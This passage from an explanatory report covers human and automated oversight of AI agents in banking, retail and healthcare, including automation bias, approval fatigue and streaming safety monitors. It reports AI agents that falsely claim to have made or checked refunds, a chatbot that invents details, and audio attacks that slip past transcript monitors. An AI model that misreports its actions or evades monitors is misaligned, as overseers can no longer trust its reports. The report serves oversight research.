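Waiting can make an alert more accurate. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) compares people with models at predicting personal attacks in Reddit discussions. Nine volunteers read the comments one at a time and decided after each whether to raise an alert. In their second round they wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the discussions that stayed civil, compared with 36 per cent for the best existing model. They did this mainly by holding back when they expected people to calm down. The model's own estimate of tension fell immediately after 61 per cent of its alerts, but after only 24 per cent of the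 volunteers'.

Because they were cautious, the volunteers missed 44 per cent of the discussions that did end in an attack. Kim and colleagues then made the model similarly cautious. It simulates possible next comments and delays its alert if some of them would reduce the tension. This substantially cut false alarms without lowering overall accuracy.

These were arguments between people, and a bank's customers may behave differently with an AI. Still, the result suggests timing alerts differently for different problems. An annoyed customer may cheer up after the next reply, so a monitor can reasonably wait a turn before sending an alert. A false statement about a refund will still be false a turn later, and the customer may hang up before then, so the monitor should send that alert immediately.

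### Alerts at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened after different kinds of alert in a field experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. In August 2024, an AI agent handled routine customer-service chats by text while workers supervised it and answered other customers. One monitor checked for requests that the AI couldn't handle, and another checked for frustrated customers. An alert from either monitor passed the chat to the worker, who could also take over without an alert.

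Wang and colleagues compared 11,069 of these chats with similar chats that people had handled from start to finish:

| How the chat reached a person | Share of chats | Change in customer rating (out of 5) | Change in repeat contacts within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert about a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alert about a frustrated customer | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6.0 percentage points |
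| Worker took over without an alert | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −0.86 | No clear change |

Takeovers worked well when the AI had reached the limit of its abilities, but badly after alerts about customer frustration, which tended to come late in the chat. Workers also put less effort into chats with frustrated customers, sending an average of 8.9 messages after the alert, compared with 10.0 after an alert about the AI's abilities, and taking the initiative in 44 per cent of chats, compared with 58 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers thought these customers were beyond help. Pay may not have encouraged them to try harder, because it depended on the volume of these chats and didn't include the quality bonus that workers could earn on others.

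The comparison doesn't show whether earlier alerts would have prevented the drop of 0.93 points. Wang and colleagues matched chats on how they began, including the mood of the customer's first message. The chats in the second row all became frustrating later, but the matched chats may not have. Some of those frustrated customers would probably have given low ratings however early a person stepped in. Workers also chose which chats to take over without an alert, and they may have chosen ones they could fix.

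Customers in the last row, whose chats never reached a person, gave ratings almost as low as those in the second row, though they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the AI's style of communication. If so, many customers disliked chats that contained nothing for a monitor to detect.

A person took over nearly two-thirds of the chats, even though Alibaba had selected them as suitable for the AI. A more capable agent today would presumably need fewer takeovers. Each alert in the experiment transferred the chat automatically, so workers could not first listen or send a private instruction.

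### What the person taking over needs to know

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noticing a problem from intervening, and adds that a safe handover requires enough awareness of the situation. Different people can do the two jobs. In Google's product, for example, the supervisor who sees the alert can transfer the call to a colleague, who then has to find out what has happened so far.

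Hall says the most common complaint from callers after a transfer is "I already explained this." To prevent this, the LiveKit guide recommends an "evidence pack" with a summary, the full transcript, details such as account numbers and amounts, and the customer's history. LiveKit's software puts the caller on hold, rings the supervisor and briefs her privately before connecting the two.

A supervisor could read a 50-word summary in about 13 seconds, while the transcript of half a normal call would take about a minute and a half. But neither Hall nor the Google and UltraCart guides report tests of whether summaries make takeovers faster or more accurate.

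A summary can also repeat the AI's mistake. If a program summarised the late-fee call from the transcript alone, it might write "Customer asked about a $35 late fee; refund arranged," and the supervisor would have no reason to doubt it. The summary should separate what the AI said from what the bank's records show, and flag any difference.

In one of the Alibaba chats, a customer had paid 653 for a product and received a refund of only 598. The AI replied that it had verified the refund and found no issue. The worker who took over checked the order, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest of the money. A summary that repeated the AI's answer would have misled the worker.

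The takeover itself takes time. UltraCart lets the supervisor choose between an announced handover, in which the AI tells the customer that a person is joining, and an immediate one, which cuts the AI off without warning. The announced handover normally takes a few seconds, but if the AI is still on the line after about 14 seconds, the software offers to disconnect it. An announcement is kinder to the customer, but if the AI is giving dangerous advice, the supervisor should cut it off at once.

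The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Hall recommends a time limit for each kind of request, after which the software contacts a backup, and warns that requests can go unanswered without anyone noticing if nobody watches the queue. Hall's suggested limit of five minutes for anything involving a customer seems long for someone waiting on the phone, since the whole call in the earlier examples lasts five minutes.

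After the supervisor has dealt with the problem, she can hand the call back to the AI for routine steps such as confirming details. Hall notes that the software must detect that she has left before the AI starts talking again. The AI also needs a record of what she did. If she has already refunded the $35 and the AI then requests the refund it promised, the bank will pay the customer twice.

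## Do supervisors catch errors or defer to the AI?

Alerts and summaries help a supervisor only if she looks at them critically. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have identified several reasons she might not.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output, or its lack of a warning, despite evidence that it is wrong. Suppose the AI's summary of the late-fee call wrongly lists "refund arranged" and the supervisor repeats this to the customer without opening the payment log. She has made an error of commission because she acted on wrong information. If the monitor mislabels the call as healthy, so she never looks at it, she has made an error of omission.

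Complacency, which is closely related, means checking the system too little because it usually works, and often because the supervisor is busy with something else. The vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch, and it can affect someone who doesn't trust the system at all. Deskilling, or loss of skill, happens more slowly. A supervisor who hasn't handled a refund herself for two years may not recognise a bad one, however alert she is.

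### Watching for something that rarely happens

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the classic study of vigilance in 1948, after the wartime air force asked how long a radar operator could keep a reliable watch. His participants watched a plain clock face for two hours. A pointer moved round it in one-second steps, and 12 times in each half hour it jumped two steps at once. They had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about one in six double jumps in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

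A supervisor who read transcripts without alerts would see errors much less often. In the earlier example, 50 of the bank's 10,000 daily conversations were harmful. If she follows two five-minute calls at a time, she gets through 24 an hour and comes across a harmful one about every eight hours. Mackworth's watchers had 24 double jumps an hour, 200 times as many, and people generally miss more signals when they are rarer. A conversation is more interesting than a clock, but a false promise is harder to recognise than a double jump. The clock test is therefore better evidence of how soon attention fades than of how many errors she would miss.

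Lisanne Bainbridge's essay "Ironies of Automation" (1983) drew on this kind of research to criticise the design of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is often the hardest part. They install the machine because it outperforms people, then ask a person to check that it is working. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the central irony that as a system does more, its operators lose skill and awareness of the situation, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. If a voice agent handled 199 calls in 200 correctly, its supervisor would have little to do except deal with the one that went wrong.

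Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people become complacent about an automated task when other tasks compete for their attention. In an experiment that Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the gauges missed few failures.

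The bank supervisor's job resembles the harder version of that task, because she has several calls to follow and the agent is nearly always right. Giving the job to a more senior colleague or to two people would not necessarily solve the problem. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

### Following advice that is wrong

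Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, many of them from healthcare. In the experiments they could combine, wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with having no advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes a strict measure of the bias that Goddard and colleagues proposed. It counts only the cases in which a person first gives the right answer, then sees wrong advice and switches to it. This leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway.

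A trial in the summer of 2025 tested whether physicians defer to a language model. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The investigators offered half of them the model's unaltered recommendations and the other half a set with errors planted in the recommendations for three cases.

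In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians offered unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases contained planted errors, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Only about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

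But every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so part of the gap may reflect the good advice that the second group lacked on three cases, rather than harm from the bad advice. The task also differed from supervising a live call. The physicians had twelve and a half minutes for each case and had to produce their own diagnosis. The bank supervisor has seconds, but once she has the log open, she has the much simpler task of checking whether the agent requested the refund.

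Experience offers some protection against deferring to an AI when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

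| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experimenters built trust with only ten correct answers, whereas a voice agent may give hundreds before its first serious mistake. But errors were much more common in the experiment than at the bank, which should have given the radiologists more reason to be suspicious.

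*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that training protected doctors. It tested 20 trainee radiologists at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases, and the odds of automation bias were about 91 per cent lower among the more advanced trainees. The size of that effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

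*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a live call. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a voice model. In a randomly chosen portion, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the rest, it still produced suggestions, but the doctor never saw them.

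These hidden suggestions provide the comparison that the trial in Pakistan lacked. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 per cent of the time if they couldn't. Most of the agreement therefore came from hard cases that misled both the doctor and the AI, and deference could explain only the remaining 17 percentage points. That difference was not statistically significant, so the true effect might be large or there might be none.

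The assistant also helped doctors reach the right diagnosis, which was among their three best guesses in 74.6 per cent of consultations with it and 62.3 per cent without it, though consultations with it took about 11 per cent longer. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Like the bank supervisor, the doctors had to read a screen while following speech. But they led the conversation and could always ask the patient another question, whereas she has to interrupt a conversation between two others.

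Research is inconsistent on whether people defer more to AI when they are rushed. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. The more certain problem is that a rushed supervisor may not check the payment log at all.

Doctors in ordinary practice may also defer less than those in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A program could tell the two sets of notes apart little better than chance, and the investigators found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. That seems fair for wholesale copying, but the results are weaker evidence about deference to errors, because accepting an occasional wrong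 assessment would hardly change the average note.

### Approving what an agent asks to do

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use AI agents to write code. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, found that the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning as it appeared, and those who did only skimmed it. Yet developers should be good overseers of these agents, because they understand the work and can usually stop an agent whenever they like.

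The developers had some good reasons to check an agent's result rather than follow its work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that checking the result was easier because the developers had already broken their projects into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. An agent's account of its reasoning could also be confident and wrong. When developers did notice a problem midway, such as an agent running for unusually long, correcting it often failed. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

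Reviewing finished work makes sense for code, because a developer can test it before anyone uses it. But developers found it hard to understand code they had not written, and after each correction they had to review all of it again in case the agent had changed something else. Some coped by treating code that passed its tests as correct. One still read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system.

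Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and interviews can't measure how many errors people missed. Still, experienced users who could stop an agent midway mostly chose not to watch it, even though several felt they had little control over how it worked. The bank supervisor can't skip watching so easily, because by the time she has a finished transcript, the customer has left with a false belief about his $35.

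Agents also interrupt people to ask for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. A hold on refunds could have this effect on the supervisor. The approval rate alone wouldn't show whether it had, just as the tutors' high acceptance rate did not prove that they deferred to LearnLM.

Suppose 98 of every 100 refund requests are correct. A supervisor who checks each one perfectly will approve 98, and one who clicks "approve" without reading will approve all 100. Their approval rates are almost the same, even though the second supervisor misses every error. She is also right 98 per cent of the time, so she may never have reason to suspect that she has stopped checking.

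### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reliable oversight requires attention, critical judgement and a good knowledge of the work. People keep these abilities by using them, and they use them less as the AI does more of the work. A person supervising a capable system therefore gradually becomes less able to notice its mistakes or take over from it.

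They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on human approval. If tired overseers approve anything that sounds fluent, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, even if nobody intends it to.

The loop is a hypothesis, and much of the recent evidence for the rest of the argument concerns people who use AI to do their own work rather than supervise an AI that is talking to someone else. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

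A colonoscopy study provides more direct evidence on skill. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

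The fall may have had other causes. Zhou points out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly.

The Polish centres never withdrew the tool, so that study can't show what happens after AI is gone. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a similar tool. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 per cent of examinations before, 31.5 per cent during and 30.0 per cent after. The rate did not change significantly between the first and last periods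 for either experienced or inexperienced doctors.

The Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a lasting decline among experienced doctors as large as the Polish study estimated. In the Polish study, the odds of finding a growth fell by 31 per cent after adjustment, while the Norwegian confidence interval runs from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. A smaller decline is still possible, and the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

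Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, appearing while doctors still rely on the tool for other patients and disappearing once it is removed. If they are right, the Polish study is more relevant to the bank, because the bank's supervisor works with the AI every day and has to manage without its help when it goes wrong. She may also lose more skill than the doctors, who still carried out every examination themselves, because she may hardly ever handle a whole call.

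Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' performance in examinations without AI did not decline over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve with experience over that time, which could hide some loss of skill.

People can also learn from an AI they oversee. Several of the tutors who supervised LearnLM said they had picked up new teaching practices from its drafts. Nobody tested whether they taught better afterwards, but the claim is plausible, since they had to read each draft closely enough to decide whether to send it as their own, and they still wrote to other pupils themselves.

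The protective effect of expertise is compatible with Mitchell and colleagues' argument. A bank that starts using voice agents can choose supervisors who have taken thousands of calls. But if the agents then take nearly all the calls, the next generation of supervisors will not have that experience.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that agents ask people to authorise actions, whereas search engines only return results, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second argument seems stronger, because a supervisor who has learned where one agent tends to go wrong may have to start again after the next update.

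Some evidence suggests that people who stop doing a task may become worse at judging it, but it does not establish that oversight always weakens the overseer's judgment. It is unknown how quickly the judgment of someone who supervises conversations would decline.

### Remedies that fit a live conversation

The bank could plant errors to test whether its supervisors notice them. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break or retraining. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff watch. To avoid misleading real customers, the bank could plant the errors in calls with actors or synthetic callers that look like real ones on the supervisor's screen.

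Judging one supervisor would require many calls with planted errors. If she catches 15 of 20, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent. If a whole team catches 75 of 100, the range for the team's rate narrows to roughly 65 to 83 per cent. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may help keep supervisors alert, but a real customer may have to wait while a supervisor deals with a fake one.

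Short shifts counter the vigilance decrement. When Mackworth let people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their detection stayed steady over the session. This schedule would suit phone calls, because a supervisor who shares a pool of five-minute calls can usually stop between them. But the breaks require more staff. If ten supervisors shared 200 lines and half of them were always off watch, the average wait for help would rise from a fifth of a second to about 66 seconds, on the earlier assumptions about alerts.

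Supervisors could spend some of that time answering customers themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work, which should help preserve their skills. But answering customers is still work, so it may restore their attention less than Mackworth's breaks did.

Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. This can reduce anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which it reduced over-reliance on AI. Other results are less encouraging. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. A 2014 trial listed in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that strategies for making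 doctors rethink their diagnoses did not reduce bias, although it studied their own reasoning rather than their use of AI.

Supervisors don't have time to do this for each sentence of a phone call, but it could work for a hold. While the agent keeps talking, the software could show the supervisor the customer's account, ask her whether a refund is due, and only then reveal what the agent has requested. The bank should expect some resistance, because early evidence cited by Mitchell and colleagues suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

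Explanations from the AI are a riskier aid. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task alone. That supports mentioning the missing log entry in an alert, as suggested earlier, but a paragraph justifying the agent's claim that it made the refund could increase over-reliance.

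Accountability can help, depending on what supervisors are accountable for. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny, which would include the bonus for short calls mentioned earlier, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved.

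The evidence on training is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, while Goddard and colleagues listed training among the things that may reduce it. The physicians in the Pakistan trial were vulnerable after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether they would have done worse without it. Training about specific errors seems more promising than a general warning to be careful. A supervisor who knows that the agent sometimes announces refunds it has not requested knows to check the refund record.

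The bank could also measure how long supervisors take to approve each request. Mitchell and colleagues consider it a warning sign when review times fall while the approval rate stays the same. If a supervisor who used to spend 20 seconds on a refund request now spends three, she is probably no longer opening the log. But she may have become faster, and a supervisor who knows she is being timed can leave a request on the screen for 20 seconds without reading it. A test with planted errors is harder to cheat, because she has to find the errors to pass.

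## What can people decide before the conversation starts?

Most of the problems described so far come from asking a supervisor to judge something while a customer waits. An organisation can move some of those judgements to a time when nobody is waiting. It can keep the AI away from the riskiest subjects and let a person deal with them later, or hold certain actions until a person approves them. It can also write rules in advance and have an automated monitor apply them during the conversation, though people then don't judge the individual cases.

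### An AI that takes the history but gives no advice

In the Boston clinic, a physician had to give full attention to every chat patients had with AMIE, Google's medical chatbot. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a version called g-AMIE that nobody has to watch. g-AMIE asks about symptoms and medical history but must not give individual medical advice, defined in the paper as a diagnosis or a recommendation (a treatment, test or referral) tailored to the patient.

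When the chat ends, g-AMIE writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan before this review.

Telling the model not to give advice isn't enough, because worried patients ask for it and a model trained to be helpful may give it. A second program therefore checks each of g-AMIE's messages before the patient receives it and rewrites any that contain advice, making up to three attempts per message.

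Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement by text chat, with actors playing patients in 60 written scenarios. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (both often work under a physician's supervision). The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE and write the same kind of notes. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had taken the history, and independent physicians rated the results.

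| Share of the 60 scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the chat | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by an AI model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewing physician's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

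The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, because nobody had trained them to work this way and physicians in particular are used to telling patients what they think. But raters found no g-AMIE chat that definitely contained advice, and the results suggest that an AI can take a good history without giving much.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 per cent less time than physicians in an earlier study had spent on a whole text consultation. The saving in the LearnLM simulation was only 14 per cent, but the g-AMIE figure comes from comparing two separate studies. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, report that the reviewing physicians found the work mentally demanding and that g-AMIE's long notes slowed them down.

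The last row of the table, however, shows that the physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four scenarios and made it worse in 13. Independent raters also thought that the physician had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3 per cent of cases. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the physicians did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had made up, and they sometimes added safety advice. Still, the main benefit of the review in this study may have been that a licensed physician took responsibility for the advice, rather than any improvement in the advice itself.

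Better tools might help, since the physicians could only send the message or request a follow-up. In interviews, some wanted to ring the patient, order tests or call an ambulance. The study also had only one rater per case, although raters often disagree about what counts as advice. When three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE chats, they agreed on 80 per cent. The study used actors with written scenarios, who cannot replace real patients, but Google has since launched a nationwide study of AI in actual virtual care.

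Deferring all advice could be dangerous in an emergency. In one scenario, the patient didn't mention until near the end of the chat that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. Advice to seek urgent care shouldn't have to wait for a physician to review it. g-AMIE and both groups of clinicians missed some cases that needed a higher level of care, so anyone who deploys such a system would have to write an exception for emergencies and test it thoroughly.

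A bank could limit its voice agent in a similar way. The agent could explain the late fee and record the complaint, while a staff member decided on the refund and called the customer back. This would also make errors easier to detect. If the agent is never allowed to promise a refund, a monitor can treat every such promise as an error without checking the payment log. But customers who are clearly owed $35 would have to wait for a call.

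### Holding an action while the conversation continues

A hold is less restrictive. The agent can discuss the refund and request it, but the payment system doesn't issue it until a person approves. Vedadi and colleagues describe a similar hold on prescriptions at K Health, an American online clinic. Its chatbot interviews the patient and suggests possible treatments, but a physician must review the case before any prescription goes out.

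Holding everything would waste the supervisor's time and probably lead to the approval fatigue described earlier. The bank has to choose which actions to hold, and the choice depends mostly on how hard a mistake is to undo and how much harm a delay would do:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Harm from a delay | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze a card that the caller reports stolen | Yes | High, since a thief may be using it | Act at once, review afterwards |
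| Connect a caller in danger to a person | Yes | High | Act at once |
| Refund a small fee | Usually | Low | Act at once below a set amount |
| Send money to a new payee | Often not | Usually low | Hold |
| Send money to a new payee just before a house purchase deadline | Often not | High | Hold, at the front of the queue |
| Issue a prescription | Not after the patient takes the medicine | Depends on the illness | Hold, with a separate route for urgent cases |

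The fifth row is the hardest because neither acting nor waiting is safe. The bank has to have enough staff that someone is free within minutes. The first row isn't perfectly safe either, since a customer whose card freezes by mistake could be stranded abroad without money.

A company can't rely on an ordinary content filter to identify irreversible actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that such a filter's decision on a command to delete every file on a computer depends on the surrounding text, not on whether the deletion can be undone. Somebody has to go through the agent's tools beforehand and mark the irreversible ones.

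The bank can set the limit for small refunds using two earlier assumptions, that a check costs $2 of staff time and that two refund requests in 100 are wrong. Paying a $35 refund unchecked then loses the bank 70 cents on average, so checking it costs more than it saves. The two costs are equal at $100, so the bank could let the agent pay refunds up to that amount and hold anything larger for staff to check.

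Suppose a customer rings about $240 in duplicate charges. One minute into the call, the agent submits a refund request, which is held for a supervisor's approval. The agent tells the customer, "I've asked a colleague to approve this," and while it waits, it confirms his contact details and explains how refunds work. If the supervisor opens the request after 80 seconds (the average wait with 20 lines in the earlier example) and takes 30 seconds to check the charges, the customer has an answer less than three minutes into the call.

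The bank also has to decide some of the wording in advance. During the hold, the agent may say only that it has requested a refund. If nobody has answered the request by the end of the call, the agent should tell the customer when to expect a decision, and the money should stay where it is.

A final check before the goodbye might have helped the man with the late fee, though a hold would not have. *Balancing the tradeoffs of supervisor LLMs in real-time conversations*, an article from Replicant, a company that sells voice agents, describes asking callers to wait briefly at the end of a call while a slower AI model reviews the whole conversation for false statements. With access to the payment log, such a model could have detected that there was no refund. Replicant gives no figures on how long callers wait or how many errors the check finds.

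### Monitors fast enough for speech

An automated monitor checks g-AMIE's messages. People wrote its definition of medical advice and chose the examples in its instructions, but no person reads a message before the patient does. The monitor correctly classified about 96 per cent of the turns that the medical students had labelled.

Even a 4 per cent error rate adds up over a conversation. The labelled chats averaged 13 turns, and if errors were independent, about 41 per cent of chats that long would contain at least one error. The share of patients who received forbidden advice would be lower, because some errors would be unnecessary rewrites of harmless messages, and g-AMIE already avoids most advice.

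Checking also takes time. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, checks only the final draft of a reply, because checking after every step would noticeably slow the agent. But a system that checks this way can't start talking until the draft is finished. Most chat and voice systems pass on each token, a word or part of a word, as the model writes it. A streaming classifier checks the reply while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway.

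Developers could rerun an ordinary classifier after each token, but *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) notes that this repeats a lot of work. Newer classifiers are trained on partial replies instead. The one in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) checks each token as it arrives and labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. People at the company that uses it choose once for all conversations between a strict setting, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose one, which lets it through.

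In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained StreamGuard to estimate how harmful an unfinished reply is likely to become. They took partial replies to unsafe requests, had four language models continue each one four times, and averaged the harm scores of the 16 continuations. A reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high score even though it contains no instructions yet.

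*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a reply one sentence at a time. A buffer holds back each sentence until the monitor approves it, while the model writes the next one. Each check takes 36 milliseconds. An average reply in the tests needed 16 checks, which would add 576 milliseconds if the model stopped for each. Because the checks overlap with the writing, the total added delay was 36 milliseconds at all but the fastest writing speed.

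| Monitor | Unsafe replies caught | False alarms on harmless replies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard (largest version) | 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence; 2.5% later; 4.9% missed | 4.5% | 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision across the monitors tested |
| Qwen3Guard (largest streaming version, strict) | 89.9% by the end of the first unsafe sentence; 2.2% later; 7.9% missed | 4.6% | Same range |
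| SentGuard | 90.5% within the first two sentences | 7.41% | 36 milliseconds per reply at most speeds |

The first two rows come from the same tests by Kavumba and colleagues. SentGuard's figures come from different tests, and the measures also differ, so the table doesn't show which monitor is best. If StreamGuard stops a reply at the end of an unsafe sentence, the user may already have seen that sentence, unless the system also has a buffer.

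These monitors are far quicker than the human supervisor in the earlier calculation, who needed a two-second delay to stop the first word. In a cascade, where a language model writes text for a separate speech program, a model that produces 80 tokens a second would finish one of SentGuard's average replies (160 tokens, or roughly 120 words) in two seconds, while saying it aloud would take about 48 seconds. The voice would have to wait for the first short chunk of text and its check, which adds about 0.16 seconds. After that, the monitor would stay well ahead of the voice.

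Full-duplex models, which produce sound directly, are harder to monitor. Yu and colleagues developed SentGuard only for text, and they warn that harmful content in audio may have no clear sentence boundaries. Monitors that rely on transcripts have a major blind spot for harmful sounds other than speech, according to *AudioGuard* (2026). Transcripts also omit how words are spoken, and *Not the Same Protector* (2026) cites research in which attacks that exploited delivery got models to give restricted answers far more often than text did.

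A bigger problem for the bank is that these monitors don't check statements about refunds. The Qwen Team's categories include violence, crime, sexual content, self-harm and personal data, and "We will refund your late fee within five days" fits none of them. The bank would need its own monitor to compare statements about refunds with the payment log. Replicant recommends roughly this approach, using several small monitors that each check for one kind of error, because a single model that checks for everything is slower.

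False alarms matter more when the monitor acts by itself. If 7.41 per cent of harmless replies set it off, nearly half of all calls with eight replies would have at least one needless interruption. The rate on ordinary bank calls would probably be much lower, since the tests deliberately include harmless replies on sensitive subjects, but the bank would have to measure it. Somebody also has to decide what the customer hears when the monitor stops a sentence. Sudden silence would alarm the customer, so the agent needs a prepared line such as "let me check that for you".

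### Grow Therapy's coach

The fullest account of this in daily use comes from mental health care. Grow Therapy, an American company, connects patients with more than 25,000 therapists and other clinicians, and offers them a text-based AI coach between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations with the coach over about ten months.

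Much of the work came before the first conversation. Clinical psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which tell it to help people reflect and practise skills from their therapy. The coach must not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide someone through trauma or handle a crisis, and sends people to their therapist for those things. The psychologists also wrote test conversations with simulated clients. In one, the client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he is taking more medicine than his doctor prescribed. Therapists tried the coach, and outside specialists attempted to make it break its rules.

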